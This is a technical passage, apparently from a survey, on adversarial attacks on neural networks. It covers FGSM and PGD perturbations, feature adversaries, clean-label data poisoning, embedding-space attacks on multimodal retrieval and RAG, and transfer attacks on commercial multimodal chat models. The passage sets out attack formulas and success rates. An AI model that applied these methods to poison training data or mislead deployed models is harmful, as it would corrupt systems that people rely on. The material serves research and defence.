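3. With ε = 0.03, the attacked input is (0.57, 0.53, 0.08, 0.02).
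4. The new feature vector is (0.49, 0.51), a shift of (−0.06, 0.06). Its dot product with w_2 − w_1 = (−1, 1) is 0.12, which exceeds the margin of 0.10, and the network now predicts class 2.

The largest input is still x1, so the correct answer is still class 1. FGSM succeeds here with any budget above 0.025, while changing the true class takes a budget of 0.05. Half of the shift comes from x3 and x4, which don't affect whether class 1 or class 2 is correct.

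On full-size tasks, Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates of 99.9% for a linear classifier of MNIST digits and 89.4% for a deeper network, both with ε = 0.25. The deeper network gave its wrong labels an average confidence of 97.6%. Although 0.25 is a quarter of the range of pixel values, MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also made GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

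### How tiny changes add up

Consider one neuron that takes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with weights of average size 0.1. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.05, a typical pixel contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the change in the sum. When every pixel moves in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions all have the same sign and the total is

784 × 0.005 = 3.92.

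If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their average total is zero, and its typical size is

√784 × 0.005 = 28 × 0.005 = 0.14.

If the sum is a logit, a rise of 3.92 multiplies that class's odds against any other class by about 50, while a rise of 0.14 multiplies them by 1.15. The two changes have the same size in every pixel, so the 28-fold difference between the rises comes from the changes' direction. This ratio equals the square root of the number of pixels, whatever the size of the weights. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has about 150,000 input values, it would be almost 390.

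This explains why noise is a poor imitation of an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 in every pixel, and FGSM still caused errors on 86% to 90% of digits.

FGSM approximates a deep network as a single weighted sum by treating the gradient at x as constant across the whole perturbation budget. The attack's success suggests that this approximation is often close enough, but researchers dispute whether near-linearity is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

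### Projected gradient descent

As the input moves, some neurons switch on and others off, and the gradient changes. An attacker can correct for this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test:

x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x(k), y)) ).

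The search starts at a random point within the budget ε of the original image. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value is then more than ε from its original, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.50 and ε is 0.30, the projection changes 0.81 to 0.80.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can change direction along the way. In the toy network, the signs of the gradient stay the same throughout the budget, so extra steps would not help.

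Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly equal, although the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget. An image therefore has many adversarial examples of similar strength. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much stronger ones, but acknowledge that their search could have missed isolated exceptions.

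### Following the change through the layers

Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could stretch a change to its input. Their bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product limits the stretch across the whole network to a factor of about 790,000. Small bounds would have ruled out adversarial examples. These bounds are too large to do that, but they don't prove that adversarial examples exist, because there may be no change that every layer stretches by its maximum.

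Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the stretching in the photograph classifier Inception V3. At each layer l they computed

E_l = ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖,

the size of the shift relative to the original feature vector. They averaged it over 30 attacked images and compared it with the effect of random noise. The adversarial shift grew from layer to layer and ended far above the random one.

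A filter that removed most of the change from the pixels did not stop the remainder from growing again through the layers. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255, the filter cut the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy was 13.8%, against 14.4% with no filter. Liao and colleagues then trained a filter to restore the logits instead of the pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the filtered images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked ones. This is good evidence that the direction of a pixel change matters more than its size, but it is weak evidence of a good defence because the attacks did not take either filter into account.

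Researchers disagree about where in a network the small change grows. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, followed attacked images through five image classifiers. The average distance per activation between the original and attacked vectors stayed small until the last layer, where it jumped. The angle between them often widened much earlier.

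In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how far altering an image shifts the activations at each stage of a network, using 12 combinations of network and dataset. They divided the mean squared shift at each stage by that at the stage before, and used cropped, mirrored and noisy images to set a normal range for this ratio. At least one ratio exceeded the normal range in 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all the ratios, which Yun and colleagues take as a sign that the damage is concentrated in a few places.

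That second figure overstates how concentrated the growth is, because growth multiplies from stage to stage. With ratios of 8, 2, 2 and 2, the largest is 57% of the sum, but the other three together also multiply the squared shift by 8. The stage with the largest ratio varied too. For CIFAR-10, it was most often the step from the last feature vector to the logits. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was a late block in one family of networks and the first stage in another.

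Distances at different layers are also hard to compare, because each layer has its own scale. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports the same difficulty in comparing different networks. Using nearest neighbours avoids much of the problem, because multiplying every vector in a layer by ten doesn't change the order of the neighbours.

In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) used a perturbation budget of 0.3 to attack a 16-layer network that classifies MNIST digits. At four layers, they found the training image whose feature vector was closest to the attacked image's and checked whether it showed the correct digit.

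| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| After FGSM | 69.2% | 44.5% | 26.4% | 23.3% | 19.9% |
| After PGD | not reported | 18.5% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

Most FGSM images still had a nearest neighbour of the correct class at layer 4, but by layer 7 most did not. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes the same gradual change using 75 neighbours per image instead of one.

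*Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that after an attack with an L-infinity budget, almost all of a feature vector's neighbours can be from the wrong class after several layers, but after an attack that limits the L2 norm, most neighbours are often still from the correct class, even near the last hidden layer. A likely reason is that many L2 attacks look for the smallest change that works, as Szegedy and colleagues did, and stop as soon as the vector crosses the boundary, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

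### Just over the boundary, or deep inside another class?

Some attacks move an image's feature vector well into the wrong class. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made 500,000 attacked photographs, each aimed at one of the ten labels to which the networks had assigned the lowest probabilities. In the last convolutional layer of three networks, the attacked images were 7% to 34% further from images of their true class than those images were from one another. They were also 20% to 27% closer to images of the target class than images of the two classes usually are to each other.

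One neuron in the network VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. In attacked pictures, it responded to various other objects that the network mislabelled as birds, but no longer to real birds. Dong and colleagues conclude that such neurons do not truly detect the object, though a more cautious reading is that they detect it only in ordinary images.

Gorton and Lewis found another sign of deep changes when they counted the active sparse autoencoder features in the classifier ResNet18. PGD attacks multiplied the count by 1.1 to 1.4 in the early and middle layers and by 2.8 in the last layer they examined. FGSM attacks barely changed the count in that last layer. Some of the extra features may be active only because the autoencoder never trained on vectors like those the attacks produce.

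An attack that changes the features in one network's deep layers may not do the same in another network, which helps explain why attacks transfer only partially. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) measures how strongly each layer's features indicate the target class before and after an attack. Attacks built from a network's last layers had their largest effect in that network's last layers, but not necessarily in the last layers of other networks.

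Most attacks are designed only to change the network's output, and the original content can remain in the feature vectors. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, reconstructed images from the feature vectors of photographs attacked with PGD. The reconstructions looked very similar to those from the unaltered photographs, even though the network mislabeled the attacked ones.

They then designed the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) to destroy that content. For each layer, it divides the activations of the original image into those above the average at their position in the image, A, and those below it, B. It then changes the pixels, within the usual budget, to increase

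sum over layers of ( log ‖B activations‖ − log ‖A activations‖ ).

The attack thus weakens strong features and strengthens weak ones throughout the network. It uses no label or second image, unlike a feature adversary, which imitates the feature vector of a chosen image.

Ganeshan and colleagues compared the attack with three versions of PGD on ResNet-152, which ranks 1,000 possible labels for each photograph. All four attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

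| Attack | Images with a changed label | Average earlier rank of the new label | Average new rank of the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the current label | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD, to reverse the margin over the closest rival | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD, towards the least likely label | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| FDA | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The margin attack does the least beyond moving the input across the decision boundary. The new label was already one of the network's leading alternatives, and the old one stays near the top of the ranking. FDA changes slightly fewer labels, but it replaces them with unrelated ones and pushes the original far down the ranking.

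The difference matters when another system uses the feature vectors. Ganeshan and colleagues used the image classifier Inception V3 to attack photographs, then gave them to a captioning program that used a further-trained copy of that classifier. On a standard measure of quality, the captions scored 103 for unaltered photographs, 48 after PGD, 4.9 after FDA and 2.8 for an input of pure noise. PGD therefore did considerable damage but left enough information for partly correct captions. The two attacks differed much less in the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between original and attacked vectors just before the logits. In Inception V3, this distance was 0.51 for the version of PGD that moves away from the current label and 0.55 for FDA.

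## Can one input be given another input's feature vector?

A feature adversary is harder to make than an input that only has to get a wrong label. Its feature vector has to match that of another input the attacker has chosen, while a mislabeled input can be anywhere beyond the class boundary.

FGSM has already done this in the four-input toy network. It changed the input (0.60, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.57, 0.53, 0.08, 0.02), whose feature vector is (0.49, 0.51). The input (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) has the same feature vector. The correct answer is class 1 for the altered input and class 2 for the other, but any later layer would produce the same output for both. With a budget of 0.03, each of the two numbers in h can move by at most 0.06, so an attacker on this network can copy only vectors that are already close. Deep networks amplify small changes from layer to layer, which can let an attacker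 copy much more distant vectors.

The idea also applies outside neural networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes how Tatu and colleagues added noise to give any two images nearly identical feature vectors under SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing images.

### Copying a vector in a full-size network

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced feature adversaries for deep networks. They took a source image x_s and a guide image x_g, chose a layer k, and looked for the image x′ that solves

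minimise ‖φ_k(x′) − φ_k(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x_s‖∞ < ε.

φ_k(x) is the feature vector of x at layer k. The first part of the formula is the squared distance between the new image's vector and the guide's, and the condition keeps every pixel within ε of its value in the source. Sabour and colleagues solved the problem with a version of L-BFGS that can enforce such limits, usually with ε set to 10 brightness steps out of 255. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the attack needs a guide image and a layer, but no target label.

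Most of the experiments used Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, and its last hidden layer, FC7, which computes 4,096 numbers. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG CNN-S and two networks trained partly or wholly to recognise scenes gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. People could see no trace of the guide in the altered images.

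An ordinary attack aimed at the guide's class might produce the same labels, so the labels alone are weak evidence of imitation. The better measure is the distance ratio

‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖ / ‖φ(x_s) − φ(x_g)‖,

which is 1 if the attack makes no progress and 0 if the copy is perfect. At FC7, the average ratio was 0.32 with a budget of 5 and 0.12 with a budget of 10. Among more than 20,000 pairs, the ratio stayed above 0.8 in only 0.1%, even with the smaller budget. The forged vector was usually much closer to the guide's than images of the guide's class are to their own nearest neighbours. It had also left the source's class behind. With a budget of 10, only 8% of forged vectors were closer to the source's vector than two images of the source's class are on average.

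Sabour and colleagues also compared neighbours, because the same distance can mean different things in crowded and sparse parts of the space. For 100 pairs per network, they listed the three images nearest to the forged vector and the three nearest to the guide's vector, leaving out the guide itself.

| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared |
|---|---|---|
| Caffenet | 71% | 95% |
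| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% |

They viewed the forged vectors through inversion, which reconstructs an image from a feature vector. Reconstructions from early layers looked like the source image, and those from later layers looked like the guide image. The change usually began at the layer the attack had targeted.

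### Do forged vectors look natural?

Sabour and colleagues tested in two ways whether forged vectors lie in regions that no ordinary photograph reaches, as a defender might hope. Both tests used 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours as reference points. In the first, they fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the reference points, centred it on the guide, and calculated how probable the forged vector was under it. For comparison, they calculated the same probability for the five remaining neighbours and for the guide's 41st to 50th nearest neighbours.

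The second test makes no assumption about the shape of the neighbourhood. For a vector z, the guide's vector g and k reference vectors x_i, it computes

Ω(z, g) = (1/k) · sum over i of cos(x_i − z, x_i − g),

the average cosine between the direction from z to each reference point and the direction from g to the same point. Suppose the guide is at (0, 0) and the reference points are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A vector at (0.1, 0) scores nearly 1, since the reference points surround it just as they surround the guide. From (5, 0) they all lie on one side, and the score is 0.10.

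In both tests, the forged vectors resembled ordinary members of the neighbourhood. The results were similar whether the guide image came from the training set or was new to the network, so Sabour and colleagues attribute the weakness to the representation itself rather than to a failure to generalise.

These tests are easier to pass than they seem. Both centre on the guide, and the attack is designed to approach the guide, so a good enough copy will pass almost automatically. Forged vectors are unnaturally close to the guide, closer than real photographs usually are to each other, but a defender could use this only with the guide image or its vector for comparison.

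When Sabour and colleagues instead used Szegedy and colleagues' ordinary attack, which changes the label, the resulting vectors fitted poorly even among those around their nearest neighbour. The two attacks also differed in which neurons they activated. The table gives the overlap between the source and the attacked image, calculated as the number of neurons active for both divided by the number active for either.

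| Caffenet layer | Overlap, feature adversary | Overlap, label attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the feature adversary switched off many of the neurons that were active for the source and switched on a similar number of others, so the total number of active neurons hardly changed.

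### Linearity and random weights

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained ordinary adversarial examples by the near-linearity of networks. To find out whether this also explains feature adversaries, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source,

φ(x) ≈ φ(x_s) + J (x − x_s),

where the matrix J holds the rate at which each number in the feature vector changes with each pixel value. They found the best image for this approximation within the budget and gave it to the real network. Its vector never came closer to the guide's than 80% of the original distance. The full attack got to 50% or less at every layer they tested from the second convolutional layer onwards, if the budget was large enough.

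This rules out the simplest linear account, in which a single approximation at the source is accurate enough to produce the forgery, but it is much weaker evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of wrong labels. Changing a label only takes enough movement along one direction, w_t − w_s, and a rough approximation may be enough for that, whereas copying a vector at FC7 requires getting 4,096 numbers nearly right at once. A ReLU network is also exactly linear within any region where the same neurons stay active, and the full attack can recompute its gradient each time it enters a new region. Sabour and colleagues conclude only that linearity "may not explain" their images.

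In the other diagnostic experiment, they repeated the attack on an untrained Caffenet with random weights. One version had orthonormal weights, meaning the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The table gives the average distance ratios for a budget of 10.

| Layer | Numbers in the feature vector | Trained weights | Random orthonormal weights | Plain random weights |
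|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 186,624 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| The same layer after pooling and normalisation | 43,264 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

This kind of forgery therefore doesn't require training, labels, photographs or learned features, and any explanation that depends on one of these must be incomplete. The attack may work partly because the input contains many more numbers than the feature vector. Caffenet's input has 154,587, so an attacker can adjust about 38 pixel values for every number in the FC7 vector. But this can't be the full explanation, because the attack comes closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer than at the second, even though the third has more numbers than the second has after pooling and normalisation.

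A network with random weights hasn't learned to recognize dogs, so giving another input a dog's vector doesn't make the network mistake it for a dog. The experiment shows that the network's design makes vectors easy to copy, but it doesn't explain why the vectors of a trained network, which do carry meaning, are no harder to copy.

The design isn't sufficient either, and one of the failures shows that the weights matter too. Sabour and colleagues trained Caffenet further on photographs labelled by artistic style, which changed its weights but not its design. They could still copy the guide's class scores, but at FC7 the search often stopped far from the guide. They suspect that the extra training distorted the layer so that Euclidean distance was no longer a useful measure of similarity there.

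The attack was also unreliable on handwritten digits and other low-resolution pictures. It worked for some images on LeNet, a small early classifier, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. This may be partly because an MNIST digit has only 784 pixels to adjust. Sabour and colleagues suggested that the network's depth, the area of the image each neuron covers and the type of image might matter, but they did not test these factors.

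They also measured transfer between networks. On average, the other networks misclassified 54% of the images made for one network, though usually not with the guide's label.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extended the attack to any feature vector an attacker specifies, including one that belongs to no existing image.

### Collisions in the training data

The same trick works on training data, and there the attacker never has to touch the input that the network will get wrong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a target t, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image b from another class, such as a photograph of a dog. They look for a poison image p that solves

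minimise ‖f(p) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖p − b‖₂²,

where f computes the last feature vector. The first term pulls the poison's feature vector towards the fish's. The second keeps the picture close to the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. A person who checks the poison sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". When the victim trains a classification head on data that include the poison, the head learns to call that vector a dog, and the unaltered fish has nearly the same vector.

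This kind of poisoning suits attackers who can't alter the input itself, such as a face photographed at a staffed security desk. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels and could leave the poison online for an automated data collector to find. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's weights but not the rest of the training data. That assumption is plausible when a company downloads a public network and trains only a new head for its own task, a common form of transfer learning.

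"Poison Frogs!" (Shafahi et al., 2018) tested this attack on Inception V3 with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. The researchers used each of 1,099 test images in turn as the target, added one poisoned image to the training data, and trained a new head. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

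The attack's 100% success rate depends on the set-up. The head had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit all of them, including one image of a dog whose vector resembled a fish's. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can't generally expect to succeed every time.

A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Training changed the early layers until the poison's feature vector returned to those of its own class, while the target's stayed where it was. To keep the vectors together, they used 50 poisons made from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. About 60% of attacks then made the network label a bird as a dog. When the attacks aimed to make it label an aeroplane as a frog, 53% succeeded for randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% for those the network had classified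 least confidently.

When only the head was trained, the boundary between the classes rotated by 23 degrees on average to include the poison. Training all layers hardly moved the boundary and instead shifted the target's feature vector into the wrong class.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) states that a feature collision disappears and the attack fails if the victim updates the feature extractor, the part of the network that computes the vectors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) calls collision attacks brittle when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network design and training settings.

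One response was to surround the target instead of colliding with it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) uses several poisons and several known networks, so that the attack might also work on an unknown one. Suppose the target's vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors,

f(t) = sum over i of c_i f(p_i),

with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. For any linear boundary w · f + b = 0, it follows that

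w · f(t) + b = sum over i of c_i (w · f(p_i) + b).

If every poison lies on the positive side, every term in the sum is positive or zero, so the target must be on the positive side too. The poisons no longer need to match the target exactly. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) also places the target near the centre of the poisons, which leaves a margin for error if the victim's vectors differ from those the attacker computed.

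In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that the success of poisoning attacks depends heavily on the test setup, and that existing methods may not work in realistic settings. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, still tests against feature collision and assumes that the attacker knows the pretrained network.

An attacker can also poison a network with correctly labelled images without matching feature vectors. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports a method that reached 100% success with about 25 such poisons among 50,000 training images. During training, the poisons cause the network's layers to push the target towards the wrong class. A defence that looks only for collisions, for example by checking each training image's nearest neighbours, could therefore miss an effective poison.

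### Moving a picture next to an unrelated caption

Many current systems compute embeddings for pictures and text in one shared space. CLIP, a widely used example, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training moves the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. A system can then label a picture by finding the closest caption, or find the picture closest to a typed query. In such a space, an attacker doesn't need a guide image, because the embedding of any sentence can serve as the target.

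In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) paired 100 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen labels. They used projected gradient descent to raise the cosine similarity between each photograph's embedding and its new label's embedding. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two public models that map pictures, text and sound into a shared embedding space.

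| Photograph and caption | ImageBind, matched to this caption | ImageBind, cosine | AudioCLIP, matched to this caption | AudioCLIP, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true caption | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| Unaltered, random caption | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Altered by up to 1/255, random caption | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Altered by up to 4/255, random caption | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
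| Altered by up to 16/255, random caption | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

The first row helps explain why the attack is so easy. A photograph and its true caption have a cosine of only 0.29 in ImageBind, so the attacker only has to exceed that fairly low similarity, not copy the caption's vector exactly. The smallest change a standard image file can record was usually enough.

The attack also misleads systems that the attacker has never seen, provided they use the same embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues passed embeddings of the altered photographs to a picture generator, 64% of the pictures showed the attacker's chosen subject, as judged by a separate classifier. With unaltered photographs, 42% of the pictures showed the right subject. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) report the same weakness in joint image and text models. They used unnoticeable changes to match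 texts to images from several sources, with a 100% success rate.

Compressing the altered photographs as JPEG files cut the success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. Attacks designed to account for the compression raised it back to 88% and 94%, respectively.

### One picture for thousands of searches

A single altered picture can match many captions at once. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024), the attacker averages the embeddings of 100 sample captions and moves one picture's embedding towards that average. On ImageBind, with 25,000 captions as search queries over a collection of 5,000 pictures, the altered picture was the top result for 21,136 queries. No unaltered picture was the top result for more than 102. The attack reduced the share of queries whose top result was a correct picture from 48.4% to 10.9%.

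This is possible because, in ImageBind, the mean of all the caption embeddings has an average cosine of 0.454 with the individual captions, while pictures have an average cosine of only 0.311 with their own captions. The altered picture averaged 0.392 with the captions, so it was closer to a typical caption than that caption's own picture was, although it matched none of them particularly well.

When the queries were pictures too, the altered picture came first for only 4% to 20% of them, depending on the model. Picture embeddings lie closer to each other than to text embeddings, so the altered picture had to be closer to the query to rank first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits the gap between picture and text embeddings. A defence that lowers the score of any picture retrieved too often kept the general attack's picture out of first place, but that picture still reached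 the top ten for 12.2% of queries. The defence had little effect on pictures aimed at a group of related captions, and these pictures still came first for 95.3% of those captions.

Such pictures matter more when a language model answers questions from the search results (retrieval-augmented generation). In one test in *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025), the search ranked a poisoned entry first for over 90% of questions and the correct entry first for 0.4%. The model then gave the attacker's answer every time.

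Newer embedding models can be harder to attack. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) added one altered page to a collection of 1,000 document pages and gave the attacker full knowledge of the models. With CLIP, a page aimed at one question always came first. With ColPali and GME, newer models designed or further trained for document search, it came first in 40% to 80% of runs, though each rate comes from only five starting images. A page aimed at every possible question came first for at least 90% of new questions with CLIP, but for none with the newer models. Shereen and colleagues connect this with the gap between text and picture embeddings, which is wide in CLIP and small in the other two.

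### Transfer to commercial models

The owners of commercial models don't publish the weights, so an attacker has to build the altered picture on public encoders and hope that it transfers. In the 2023 experiments on adversarial illusions, this worked well between related encoders and hardly at all between unrelated ones. Pictures made on one public version of CLIP fooled ImageBind, which builds on the same design, 100% of the time, but fooled AudioCLIP, which builds on a different design, 1% of the time. Pictures made on both designs together fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time. Only 3% of pictures transferred directly to Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon, but the rate rose to 42% when the attacker could also refine them by querying Titan.

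Transfer attacks on commercial chat models have become much stronger since then. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five public encoders and matched the vectors of small patches of the picture as well as the vector for the whole. They tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each model with a budget of 16/255. The commercial model described the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. They tested the last five models in the table, which are newer, in August 2026.

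| Commercial model | Best earlier attack | Attack of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
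| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The average was 75.0% for the first six models and 66.7% for the newer five. GPT-5.6 was more resistant than its predecessors, but the newest Gemini model was not. In a smaller test with 100 pairs per model, Jia and colleagues applied six filters to the altered pictures before giving them to the models. The attack's success rate fell from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%, depending on the filter.

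*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Letting a model reason before it answers does not prevent these attacks. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), an older attack still succeeded 51.1% of the time on the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.7% on that of GPT-5.4, and the paper's own attack did better. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses one pattern of changes to steer arbitrary pictures towards a chosen target, so an attacker may not need a separate calculation for each picture. It beat the best earlier method of this kind by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o, when tested on pictures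 that had not been used to build the attack.

These success rates are only indirect evidence of a copied feature vector. Outsiders can't read the vectors inside a commercial model, and two descriptions can count as a success if they share only a main subject. Still, the imitation now transfers to other models to some extent. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, other networks made errors on the altered images, but their outputs rarely matched the guide, whereas the commercial models often describe what the attacker chose.

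Shereen and colleagues, by contrast, found no transfer in document search. Altered pages built using other models never appeared among the top five results. Their test was harder because the budget was half as large and the page had to outrank the genuine pages in the collection. The relationship between the models probably matters too. ImageBind and AudioCLIP both descend from public versions of CLIP, which made them easy targets for attacks built on CLIP. It is not publicly known whether the commercial models also descend from public encoders or have come to resemble them through similar training.

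## Do attacks exploit flaws or real patterns in the data?

An attack built on one network often works on another that shares none of its weights. This would be surprising if adversarial examples came from random defects, because separately trained networks should have different defects. A full explanation therefore has to cover both why a tiny change to an input can alter its predicted label and why the same change can fool several networks. Some researchers look for the cause in how networks compute, and others in the training data.

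### The linearity explanation

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to extreme non-linearity in deep networks, or to training that fitted the data too closely. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. As in the 784-pixel example, tiny changes to the inputs of a weighted sum can add up to a large change in the sum, and this change grows with the number of inputs.

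Goodfellow and colleagues' best evidence is a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and so can't be too non-linear. It separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. They argue that deep networks have the same problem because designers choose components such as ReLU that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. They also attribute transfer to linearity, arguing that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier and so share its weaknesses.

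If the linearity explanation is right, larger images should be easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this with versions of the same images at different resolutions. When the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, a 39-fold increase in the number of pixels, the average squared change per pixel in successful attacks fell by a factor of about 15 on one image set and 6 on another. This fits the linearity explanation, but other theories about high-dimensional inputs predict the same trend.

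### Are networks linear where attacks go?

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the explanation directly by locating the linear pieces of ReLU networks. Their algorithm finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where a neuron switches on or off. For example, a neuron whose incoming sum rises from −0.2 at one end of the line to 0.3 at the other switches on 40% of the way along. The algorithm divides the line at the first layer's switching points, then repeats the calculation on each piece for the next layer.

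Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the line from a test image to its FGSM version with a line in a random direction. On the strictest reading of the linearity explanation, the image and its attacked version should lie on the same linear piece, but the line between them crossed many. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median attack direction crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction. The gradient along the attack line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the explanation's core assumption is false.

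They have refuted the strict version, but FGSM can work without it. The attack works as long as the dot product of the gradient and the step stays large, and errors in random directions mostly cancel out in a dot product. With 3,072 input values, random errors 2.5 times as large as the gradient would typically change the dot product by only about 6%. The 250% figure doesn't show whether the real errors cancel this way. The finding about resistant networks is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

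### A theorem about random networks

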